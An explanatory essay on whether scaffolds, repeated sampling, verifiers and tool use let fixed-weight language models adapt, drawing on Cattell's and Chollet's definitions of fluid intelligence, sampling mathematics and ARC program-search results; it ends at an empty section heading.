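# Whether Scaffolding, Search and Tool Use Make Adaptable Systems out of Models That Cannot Adapt

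## What do crystallized and fluid intelligence mean, and what does a scaffold add?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, first from an enormous body of writing and then from further training on tasks. Its internal numbers (the weights) normally stay fixed after training ends. It can produce a tax letter or a sorting routine because its training data contained many examples of both, but how well it handles tasks unlike its training is a separate question. Psychologists use the term crystallized intelligence for acquired skills and knowledge that can be applied with little new thought, and fluid intelligence for the ability to work out how to handle a situation when no learned skill is ready.

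For serious work, though, people often use the model through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These wrap the model in ordinary software that calls it repeatedly, runs the code it writes, stores its notes and returns the results. This software is the scaffold, or harness. The model, scaffold, tools and memory together make up the system. The question is whether the system can be adaptable when the model is not, and the answer depends partly on what "fluid" means.

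### A distinction from psychology

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the two terms in 1943, in a paper on testing the intelligence of adults. He described fluid ability as a "purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", in new material or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field. People first form these habits using fluid ability, but can later apply them without insight. Every intelligence test measures some mixture of the two, and an adult's best performances depend more on crystallized ability.

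Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, examined the letters between Cattell and the psychologist Donald Hebb and concluded that Cattell had taken Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them. Hebb had been testing people after brain surgery. One man, who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests but below average on several non-verbal ones, and failed one of those completely. Hebb remarked that without the non-verbal tests, the man's language scores and conversation could easily have been taken as proof that his mind was unimpaired.

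That patient is a reason to be careful about judging a language model by how well it talks. But one part of Cattell's account doesn't apply to models. People build crystallized skill by using their own fluid ability, so having a lot of the skill is at least some evidence of the ability. Much of a model's skill comes from text that other people used their fluid ability to write, so a model can have the skill without the ability.

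### Efficiency, or gain from thinking?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rebuilt the idea for machines. Skill at a known task proves little, Chollet argued, because developers can "buy" it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. What matters is how efficiently a system acquires skills it didn't start with. In outline:

> intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the task × skill reached × expected value of ( generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ) ]

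The expected value is taken over the different courses of practice that could bring the system to that skill. Chollet defines the other quantities using the lengths of computer programs, starting with the shortest program that solves the task. *Priors* are the fraction of that program that the system's starting state already accounts for. *Experience* adds up what the system could learn about the program, step by step, from data that is both relevant and new to it. *Generalization difficulty* is the fraction of the program still missing given the starting system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly during practice. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores. If two systems reach the same skill at equal difficulty, but one needed four times as much prior information and experience, it scores a quarter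 as high.

Chollet leaves computation, time, energy and risk out of the denominator, though he lists them as possible additions. So a system that tries ten thousand candidate rules against three worked examples has still, on this measure, used only three examples' worth of experience. Acting in the world is different because each action can produce new data. The test of interactive games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is based on this difference. Its score depends on the number of moves, so trying moves blindly lowers the score, while reasoning steps and tool calls do not affect it.

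A rival definition, used by some people who think about the future of AI, is based on computing time. Crystallized intelligence is how well a system performs with very little thinking, such as one pass through the network. Fluid intelligence is how much it improves on that baseline when it uses its full capacity for thought, which includes procedures for spending computation, such as repeated model calls and tree search. The standard example is the Go program AlphaGo. Its policy network can propose a move in one pass, and Monte Carlo tree search then explores many possible continuations to choose a better one. On this view, the improvement in play from adding search is AlphaGo's fluid intelligence. AlphaGo scores much lower on Chollet's measure, because it needed a vast amount of play to become good at one game.

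Whether a scaffold makes a system more fluid depends on how fluid intelligence is defined. If it is the gain from extra thinking, then any loop that improves results by using more computation adds some, and the only question is how much. Retrieval is an exception, because a database that the system can consult counts as stored knowledge, which is crystallized. Under Chollet's definition, a scaffold may not make the system more fluid. Its designers may have written so much about the task into it that they did the adapting themselves, or the loop may need far more feedback than a person would.

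Chollet's definition, however, allows the network to rely on outside components. It separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" that the system produces. For example, a trained network that plays one game is a skill program, whereas an engine that writes a program to solve a puzzle it is given is an intelligent system. A fixed model inside a scaffold that writes and tests programs closely resembles the engine. ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run tests of this kind, even wrote that "refinement is intelligence" in a discussion of loops that improve an answer step by step. Chollet's is the more useful of the two modern definitions here because it is possible for a scaffold not to meet it.

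### One bug through the loop

In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka defines the language model as the raw network, an agent as a loop that uses the model with tools, memory and feedback from its environment, and the harness as the software that manages all this. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that these phases blend together.

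An online shop should charge for delivery on orders up to and including 50 euros, but customers who spend exactly 50 get free delivery. Someone asks a coding agent to fix this. The scaffold sends the model the request, along with a list of tools it may use. The model first outputs a request to search the shop's files for the word "delivery". The scaffold runs the search and adds the matching lines to the model's next input. This step, called *retrieval*, gives the model code that was never in its training data.

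Next the model makes a *tool call*, which means that it writes a command, the scaffold executes it, and the output comes back as text. This command runs the test suite, a set of small checks that the shop's programmers wrote earlier. (The file lookup was also a tool call, so the parts of a scaffold overlap.) The check for an order of exactly 50 fails, and the other eleven pass. The model then fixes the code by *trial and error*. It changes a "less than" to "less than or equal to", and the scaffold saves the edit and runs the checks again. This time a different check fails, because 50-euro gift cards, which should never carry a delivery charge, pass through the same line of code. The scaffold sends the error message back to the model, which writes a second edit that exempts gift cards, and all twelve checks pass.

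*Search*, as used here, puts the same effort into parallel attempts. The scaffold requests twenty different edits at once, runs the checks on each and keeps one that passes. Both methods depend on a verifier, which is any way to determine whether a candidate is right. In this example, the verifier is the set of twelve checks. Without a check for gift cards, the loop would have stopped one step earlier, with every check passing despite a new bug in the shop.

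Real runs are similar. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a typical one, in which the agent reads several files, runs the tests, makes an edit, tests again, fixes a style complaint and tests once more. The model does the reasoning at each step, and the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and determines when the loop is done. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* also uses "harness" for the part that provides the core loop. In Chollet's terms, the error message about gift cards is experience, and anything the designers wrote into the scaffold about how to fix bugs is a prior.

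Testing a model "without a scaffold" is a matter of degree. For its first two puzzle sets, ARC Prize gives the model a puzzle and collects an answer, with no agent harness or added tools. For its interactive games, even the "standard harness" lets the model carry notes from one move to the next. A separate "provider adapter" harness adds the model maker's own methods for managing long sessions, such as compaction, which summarises older text so that the work can continue. ARC Prize reports results from the two harnesses separately.

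### What models do alone

Two studies bear on how much a model needs any of this, though both used models that newer ones have since far surpassed.

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, gave 100 of these puzzles to language models in text form. GPT-4o, from May 2024, solved 19%, while people average about 75%. On a subset of 50 puzzles, the early reasoning model o1-preview, from September 2024, solved 18% and GPT-4o solved 16%.

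To find out why, Wu and colleagues broke the rules of ARC down into six elementary operations and made 100 puzzles for each. GPT-4o recoloured a shape correctly in 98 puzzles and filled a hollow one in 96, but moved a shape correctly in only 13. In a further test, it got 24% right when the shape moved one step straight up and 9% when it moved one step diagonally. On smaller grids, the success rate for moving rose from 13% to 28%. Direction and grid size should make little difference to a solver that has grasped what "move" means, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on pattern recognition and memorization. I wouldn't attribute all of this to poor reasoning, though.

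The model may do poorly on the puzzles partly because it receives the grids in an unfamiliar format, as rows of numbers, and writes its answer from left to right. Wu and colleagues name both among the causes.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, varied familiarity more directly. (The January version, *Trapped in the past?*, had "fluid and crystallized intelligence" in its title.) They asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were familiar, occurring at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing 20 random half-moves from the start and appeared nowhere in the database. The researchers made the rest by placing both kings and up to ten pieces a side on random squares.

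The models were GPT-3.5 (March 2023), GPT-4o, GPT-5 (August 2025), Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), mostly at their lowest reasoning settings. All of them got worse as positions became stranger. The most telling measure is illegal moves, because the rules of chess are the same in every position:

| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
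| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Claude's figures include answers in unusable notation, which made up 14.4% of all its replies. Move quality is weaker evidence, because random positions may be harder and the study had no human players for comparison.

A very small scaffold would eliminate illegal moves. It could check each move with the software library that Pleiss and colleagues used, and reject moves until the model produced a legal one. But this would not make the moves good. When the researchers excluded illegal moves, the GPT models at low reasoning still chose no better than chance in the random positions.

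A moderate reasoning setting cut GPT-5's average loss per move in random positions by 65%, to about 299 hundredths of a pawn, which is still roughly the value of a knight or bishop. In familiar positions the loss fell by 77%, so the relative gap between familiar and random positions widened, even though the model used about five times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on the random ones. Pleiss and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reasoning mostly amplifies memorization. Someone who defines fluid intelligence as the gain from thinking would count the 65% reduction as fluid intelligence.

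Newer models do much better on ARC, and by 2026 the leaders scored around 80% on its harder second edition. The ARC Prize Foundation attributes the first signs of fluid intelligence in these systems to reasoning during the task, and reports that base models without such reasoning still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. It suspects that some of the later gains came from training on many similar puzzles.

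### A one-in-five worry

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers what the distinction implies for future AI progress. It describes a sliding scale from crystallized intelligence, made up of shallow rules of thumb that work only locally, to fluid intelligence, which involves a deep model of the world and the ability to invent new tools and concepts on the spot. The post suggests that language models are nearer the crystallized end than their exam results imply. If fluid ability grows slowly, progress will depend on collecting data field by field, and will be fastest where data is easy to generate or answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. The post gives only about a 20% chance that this seriously slows AI progress compared with prominent forecasts of fast progress, and adds that weak fluid intelligence would be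 good for safety while it lasted.

The post contains evidence against its own hypothesis. Chess play has improved a lot since 2023, although the author guesses that the amount of chess in the training data has changed little. Reasoning models also keep improving as they think for longer, which a store of simple rules of thumb would not explain. One reader replied that the cost of solving ARC puzzles still suggests some brute force, since GPT-5.5 spent $1.87 and tens of thousands of tokens per puzzle on problems that people can mostly solve at a glance. Under Chollet's formula, that expense doesn't count against the model unless the tokens substitute for knowledge of similar puzzles.

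Another reader compared language models to "System 1", the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking, and described harnesses as attempts to add the slow, deliberate "System 2". If that is right, the 20% should be reconsidered, because systems built from models might not share the limits of the models alone.

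## How can a loop make an unchanging model adapt?

A model with fixed weights produces the same spread of answers each time it receives the same input. A scaffold can still get new behaviour out of it, either by asking many times and keeping an answer that works, or by changing the input by adding a file, an error message or the result of an earlier step. Asking many times is easier to analyse, so the mathematics starts there.

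### Guessing and checking

Generate-and-test means producing a candidate, checking it, and repeating until one passes. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the verifier never makes a mistake. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

> chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. With p = 0.1, that is ten attempts. Ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 44 give a 99% chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that extra attempts help most when p is neither tiny nor close to one.

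Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem without changing their weights. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from software projects, each attempt was a whole session in which the model used tools to read and edit the code. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one. A bug counted as fixed when a patch passed the project's tests, so the 56% includes any patches that passed but were wrong. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The models are long obsolete, but this pattern is the basic reason to think that a loop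 can do things its model usually can't.

### Where good guesses come from

Without any knowledge of what a good program looks like, p is extremely small. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so a blind search for a program of that length takes up to 2^L trials. That is about a million trials for 20 bits, but for 100 bits, a computer that tried a billion programs a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all.

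The classic version of this idea is Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It runs all programs side by side, halves a program's share of the computing time for every extra bit of length, and stops at the first output that passes the check. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) shows that this is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a factor of 2^L, where L is that program's length. Nobody needs to know the best program in advance, but the factor makes the method useless for most purposes. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that the method also needs a fast way to check solutions.

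*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a general form of the search that can use any probability distribution over programs, not only one that favours short ones. Each program gets time in proportion to its probability, so the slowdown is roughly one divided by the probability of the right program. The distribution can also come from experience. *The New AI* describes an adaptive Levin search that raises a program's probability after it works, and *Gigamachine* (2017) guides the search with a probabilistic grammar.

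A trained language model is a far richer distribution over programs, with most of its probability on programs that somebody might plausibly write. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right 100-bit program, the search takes about a thousand attempts, rather than the 10^30 needed with random guessing. Since a thousand is about 2^10, the model has in effect supplied 90 of the 100 bits, and the search has to find the other ten. Program search on ARC puzzles works this way.

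This calculation also shows why it's hard to say how fluid such a system is. The 90 bits are learned knowledge, which Chollet's formula counts as priors, and the system discovers only the remaining ten itself. On a problem less like the training data, the model might supply only 60 bits, and the same loop would then need about a trillion attempts.

### Checking each step

Suppose a task has five steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. If the verifier can check only the end result, all five steps have to be right in the same attempt. The chance of that is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so the system needs about 100,000 complete attempts. If the verifier can check each step before the next one starts, the same model needs about ten tries per step, or about 50 for the whole task.

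*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves for a toy task that checking a string during generation takes far fewer steps than checking only finished strings. In the task, a generator that picks 0 or 1 at random has to produce a string of D zeros. Checking only finished strings takes D × 2^D picks on average, while checking after every pick takes an average of 2D. For a string of 20 zeros, those averages are about 21 million and 40.

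But their verifier has to know whether a partial answer can still lead to a correct whole. A chess player who always knew that would never spoil a winning position. Botta and colleagues note that real step-checkers are imperfect, and that their accuracy probably depends on how unfamiliar the partial answer is. Decomposition may therefore help less on new kinds of problem, where judging progress reliably may be as hard as finding the solution. They did get good results on the practical task of writing test cases for Python functions, by training a checker and letting the generator erase its last few tokens when the checker rejected the partial answer.

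Decomposition can also work without an outside verifier if the steps are easy enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes over a million moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would have less than one chance in 10^434 of finishing without a mistake. The system sampled several answers for each move and took a vote, and it made no errors. The right move has to win every vote, so the model must usually get it right and its errors must not all agree. Because the method for solving the puzzle is well known, the experiment is good evidence about reliability over long tasks but little evidence about the ability to invent anything.

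### When more attempts stop helping

The formula for n attempts assumes the same chance of success, p, on every problem. Real problems vary in difficulty, so using an average p gives a badly wrong answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the attempts released by Brown and colleagues. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem from MATH, a set of competition questions, 27% of the time. From that average, the formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts. The problems' individual solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

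The correlation people often describe between a model's attempts comes from the problem they share, and whatever the model doesn't understand about it, rather than from one attempt influencing the next. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examined a small Llama model that had tried each of 500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions, and found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem (a correlation of about 0.0007). A failed attempt is evidence that p is low for that problem, so the next attempt will probably fail too. Bay and Yearick compare this to a survey that interviews several members of one household. They also prove that the formula, when used with the average p, can only overestimate coverage.

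As sampling continues, hard problems make up more of the remaining failures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of still having failed on any single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over a benchmark shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, because many problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Under a power law, each halving of the remaining failures multiplies the total number of attempts by a fixed factor. If that factor is four, two halvings take 16 times as many attempts and three take 64.

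Using several models gives only limited help, because different models often fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B could solve. All 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, another version of the software test, failed to fix the same 26 of its 500 bugs.

For some problems, p is effectively zero. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues point out that a language model that gives every possible text some probability would solve everything, but only with unlimited attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports a similar plateau in a much stronger model. GPT-5 solved 29% of a set of very hard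 mathematics problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs, and going from 16 to 32 runs added only 1.5 points. It then solved none of ten selected unsolved problems in 100 more runs each. These failures don't prove that p was zero. If a problem has ten steps and the model has an even chance at each, it needs about 709 attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem at least once.

Cleverer sampling doesn't remove this limit. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), a paper on spreading samples out so that they overlap less, proves that k attempts, each with probability p of success, have at most a k × p chance of producing at least one success. If p is one in a million, a thousand attempts have at most a one in a thousand chance, however the sampler arranges them.

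That limit holds only while p stays the same, however, and a scaffold can change p by changing what the model reads. In Epoch AI's collection of runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, and it was the only one with web search. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem in the hardest tier that fell to GPT-5.4 Pro after defeating every earlier model. The model had apparently found a preprint from 2011 that let it skip much of the work, and the problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. Error messages can do the same job as a preprint. In the online shop, the failed check for gift cards made the right edit likely when it had been unlikely a moment before. This is the better answer to how an unchanging model can adapt: the weights stay fixed, but the system learns something about the problem and the model responds to it.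 (Asking a model to criticise its own answer is a weaker case, since no new information comes in from outside.)

Some problems require a better model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in one pass GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems that no run of any earlier model had solved.

### Wrong answers that pass

So far the verifier has been perfect. Suppose instead that p is 0.001, and that the verifier passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 are right, and all of them pass. About 999 of the 99,900 wrong answers also pass, so only about 9% of the 1,099 accepted answers are right.

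Further sampling doesn't improve that percentage. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits one of its accepted answers at random:

> chance of submitting a right answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted, right or wrong. In the example, the chance is 6% after 100 attempts, reaches 9% after about 500 and stays there. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could pass only about one wrong answer in 9,000. Raising p to 0.1 would do the same with the original verifier, so a better model makes a mediocre verifier much more useful.

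In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on short Python exercises. They let models resample until a solution passed the standard tests, then checked that solution with a much more thorough set. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also cut off the decimals, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models had more of these false passes among their accepted solutions, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

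The more attempts a system needs before an answer passes its tests, the less likely that answer is to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation in which 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, the model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and a quarter of wrong answers pass the tests. An answer that passes on the first attempt is right about 84% of the time. An answer that passes on the third attempt, after two failures, is right only about 42% of the time, because two failures mean that the task is almost certainly hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed and found more false ones where the model had needed more attempts.

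A stronger model makes far fewer mistakes, but those it does make are much more likely to pass the standard tests. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Anyone who upgrades the model in a scaffold therefore has to measure the verifier again.

Rejecting right answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the system can try again. It still matters when attempts are few. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per bug, using a language model to judge and filter patches cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

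Without a verifier, a system can take the most common answer among its attempts. In Bay and Yearick's data, this method stopped improving by about 64 attempts. It was right on only 45% of problems, although at least one of 256 attempts was right on 88%. When the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Judges built from language models have a related weakness. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were accepted as correct by at least six of eight such judges.

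### Anything computable, eventually

One theorem seems to make all these limits irrelevant. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to an external memory that stores values under names. In each cycle, a simple scaffold takes the next prompt from the memory, sends it to the model and stores the values that the model assigns, including the name of the prompt to use next. Schuurmans wrote prompts that make the model follow the rules of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so the proof required checking just 29 cases, and the model got them all right. A frozen model with unlimited external memory can therefore compute anything that is computable.

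But the model only looks up one of 29 rules at a time, and each lookup takes a full call to a network with 540 billion parameters to write a single bit. The program the machine runs must already be in memory, and the theorem doesn't cover where that program comes from or how many examples or attempts a system would need to find it. The machine could run Levin search, which would solve any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, given enough time, but that would bring back the factor of 2^L and the 40 trillion years.

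Universality also doesn't require much understanding. Schuurmans called the model's behaviour brittle and could not get the model to handle "if, then, else" instructions reliably, so the prompts use only "if, then". Universality isn't unique to scaffolded models either. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves a similar result for a language model with no external memory, if it can keep writing without limit.

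### When search can replace insight

Someone who understands a problem may solve it on the first try. A system without that understanding can still solve it by trying repeatedly if p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is not too close to zero, a verifier can recognise success, attempts take few resources, and failures are survivable.

The lower the probability p that an attempt succeeds, the cheaper each attempt must be. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the expected cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by p, which is infinite when p is zero. Brown and colleagues paid less than a cent for each attempt at a SWE-bench Lite bug with DeepSeek's model. Five such attempts per bug solved more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o, for under a third of the money. At one cent an attempt, a success costs only $10 on average even when p = 0.001. If each attempt were a $10,000 laboratory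 experiment, a success would cost $10 million at the same p. Checking costs money too, and *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, shows that checking becomes the bottleneck when it is much more expensive than generating candidates.

A failure can do damage when the system hands over a wrong answer that passed its checks. Stroebl and colleagues calculated that if such an answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models they plotted. If it does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number is zero for almost every model, so it is better not to use those models for the task.

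An attempt may also do irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of an accident that ends the search. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that success comes first is only 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%. Practising in a simulation avoids these accidents, but the simulation then serves as the verifier and can approve plans that don't work outside it.

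## Does program search solve unfamiliar grid puzzles?

Chollet's grid puzzles suit a search loop well because each puzzle has its own rule and comes with examples to check a program against. ARC Prize now calls the original 2019 puzzles ARC-AGI-1. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains that each puzzle gives two to six example pairs, and that the rules use only ideas nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement, and same and different. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and solvers usually get two attempts.

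Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 3 0     0 0 0      5 0 0     0 0 0      0 4 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 2  →  0 0 0      0 1 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0      0 0 0     5 0 2      6 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Program search looks for code that turns each left-hand grid into the one on its right. A first candidate might flip the grid upside down. That reproduces example 1, but in example 2 it leaves the 2 in the middle row, so the check rejects it. A second candidate lets the coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns:

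```
def transform(grid):
    columns = [sorted(c, key=bool) for c in zip(*grid)]
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

The sorting step moves the empty cells of each column to the top and keeps the coloured ones in their original order. This program reproduces both examples, so the system runs it on the test grid. The 6 and the 1 end up in the bottom row, with the 4 directly above the 1.

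Passing the examples doesn't prove that the rule is right. If we delete "key=bool", the program gets shorter and still passes, because no column in the examples has more than one coloured cell. But it now sorts by colour number, so it wrongly puts the 4 underneath the 1 on the test grid. The examples are a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, in real ARC puzzles too.

### Search without a language model

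The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. In this kind of search, people write a list of grid operations, such as cropping, flipping or recolouring, and the computer tries combinations of them until one reproduces the examples. With 100 operations there are a million chains of three and ten billion chains of five, so the method finds only short programs.

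A lot therefore depends on the list of operations. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes the view that, with the right operations, even crude brute force could solve ARC at human level. But it is difficult to choose those operations before seeing the puzzles. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the 2020 entries all used some kind of brute force and together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, more than twice as many as the winner alone. Presumably the teams had written different operations, which covered different puzzles. ARC Prize took the 49% as evidence of a flaw in the test, since a puzzle that brute force can solve reveals little about intelligence.

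ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025, leaves out puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle. People with no training can solve all of its puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Case and Danger tested how far search can get on the newer puzzles without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, evolves short programs and prefers those that describe the examples most compactly, with few errors and little code. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, with each puzzle taking 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costing $0.000035. That score is surprisingly high for a test designed to resist brute force. But hand-written pattern-matchers for basic visual ideas guide the search, so the score partly reflects the designers' knowledge. The designers could also study the public puzzles while building AlexNot.

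Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24.03%. The combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two scores may come from different hidden sets, but they suggest that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

A language model can replace the fixed list of operations with everything it has learned about plausible code. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, built a scaffold that works as follows:

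1. It shows GPT-4o the puzzle as an image and as text. The text gives the position of every coloured cell, groups touching cells into shapes and, if the grid keeps its size, lists the cells that changed.
2. It asks for reasoning about the rule and then a Python program, in a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that includes worked examples. It does this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
3. It runs every program on the puzzle's examples and picks 12 that came close without being right.
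4. It shows GPT-4o what each of the 12 produced and how that differed from the correct grid, and asks for a repair. It collects about 3,000 repairs in total.
5. The programs that reproduce all the examples vote on the test grid, and the scaffold submits the most popular answers.

On ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, held-out puzzles for testing commercial models, GPT-4o alone had scored 5% with one answer per puzzle. ARC Prize measured 43% for Greenblatt's system. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost as $40,000, or roughly $400 per puzzle.

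Greenblatt's own measurements on 100 public puzzles show that repairs helped far more than extra samples. Sampling alone solved 37%, and letting the model revise programs after seeing what they got wrong raised this to 50%. Each doubling of the number of samples added only about three percentage points, so sampling alone would have needed around 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, whereas adding about 3,000 repairs was enough.

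Better descriptions of the puzzle also helped. With Greenblatt's first prompt, reaching 37% would have taken about 43,000 programs per puzzle, instead of the roughly 5,000 needed with the improved prompts. GPT-4o was bad at seeing grids and couldn't read the colours from an image larger than 12 by 12 cells. Part of the scaffold's benefit therefore came from compensating for the model's poor vision, which Greenblatt did by hand during six days of work.

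Chollet had argued that language models don't put together new programs as they work. Greenblatt replied that three claims can't all be true: that solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning along the way, that choosing among a few thousand programs isn't learning, and that language models never learn while they work. Greenblatt rejected the third, because choosing among 6,000 random Python programs would solve none of the puzzles.

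Choosing one program out of 8,000 supplies only about 13 bits of information, so most of each successful program came from GPT-4o. It is less clear how much of that was inferred from the examples and how much came from the model's training. In remarks that a reader quoted under the post, Chollet described the method as program synthesis, in which a deep learning model provides the intuition that keeps the search manageable. On this reading, the adaptation comes from the system rather than the model.

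### Evolving programs and instructions

Greenblatt's scaffold repairs a program only once. An evolutionary search asks the model for variations on the best programs, then repeats the process with the best of the new ones.

Berman (2024), in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, used this method to evolve Python functions. In the third generation, for example, three parents produce ten new functions each, and the best five of these become parents that each produce three more. At the end, the system submits the answers of the two best functions from all generations. A search that keeps only the top scorers can get stuck on versions of one wrong idea, so Berman also added ways to keep the candidates diverse. ARC Prize reports that the system wrote up to 500 functions per puzzle and scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone.

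In 2025 Berman switched to evolving instructions in English, using xAI's model Grok-4. English is better than code for a rule like "complete the damaged pattern". But a model has to carry out the instructions, so when a check fails, either the rule was wrong or the model followed it carelessly. Eric Pang stayed with Python and added a library of programs that grows as the system works, so that later searches can reuse earlier ideas. Results and approximate costs per puzzle were:

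| What the search evolves | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions (2024) | 53.6%, $29 | – |
| English instructions (2025) | 79.6%, $8.42 | 29.4%, $30 |
| Python programs with a library (2025) | 77.1%, $2.56 | 26.0%, $4 |

Pang's library seems to have saved a lot of money for a small loss in accuracy. Berman's 26-point improvement on ARC-AGI-1 is harder to interpret because the model and the language changed at the same time.

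Search can also partly make up for a weak model. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, gave several models one attempt to write a correct program for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 8%, and the open Qwen-2.5-Coder models on 1% to 2.25%. When the larger Qwen models could sample and refine 6,000 programs, they beat the single attempts of every other model except o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models that try out and correct ideas before they answer.

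### Adding a loop to a model that already reasons

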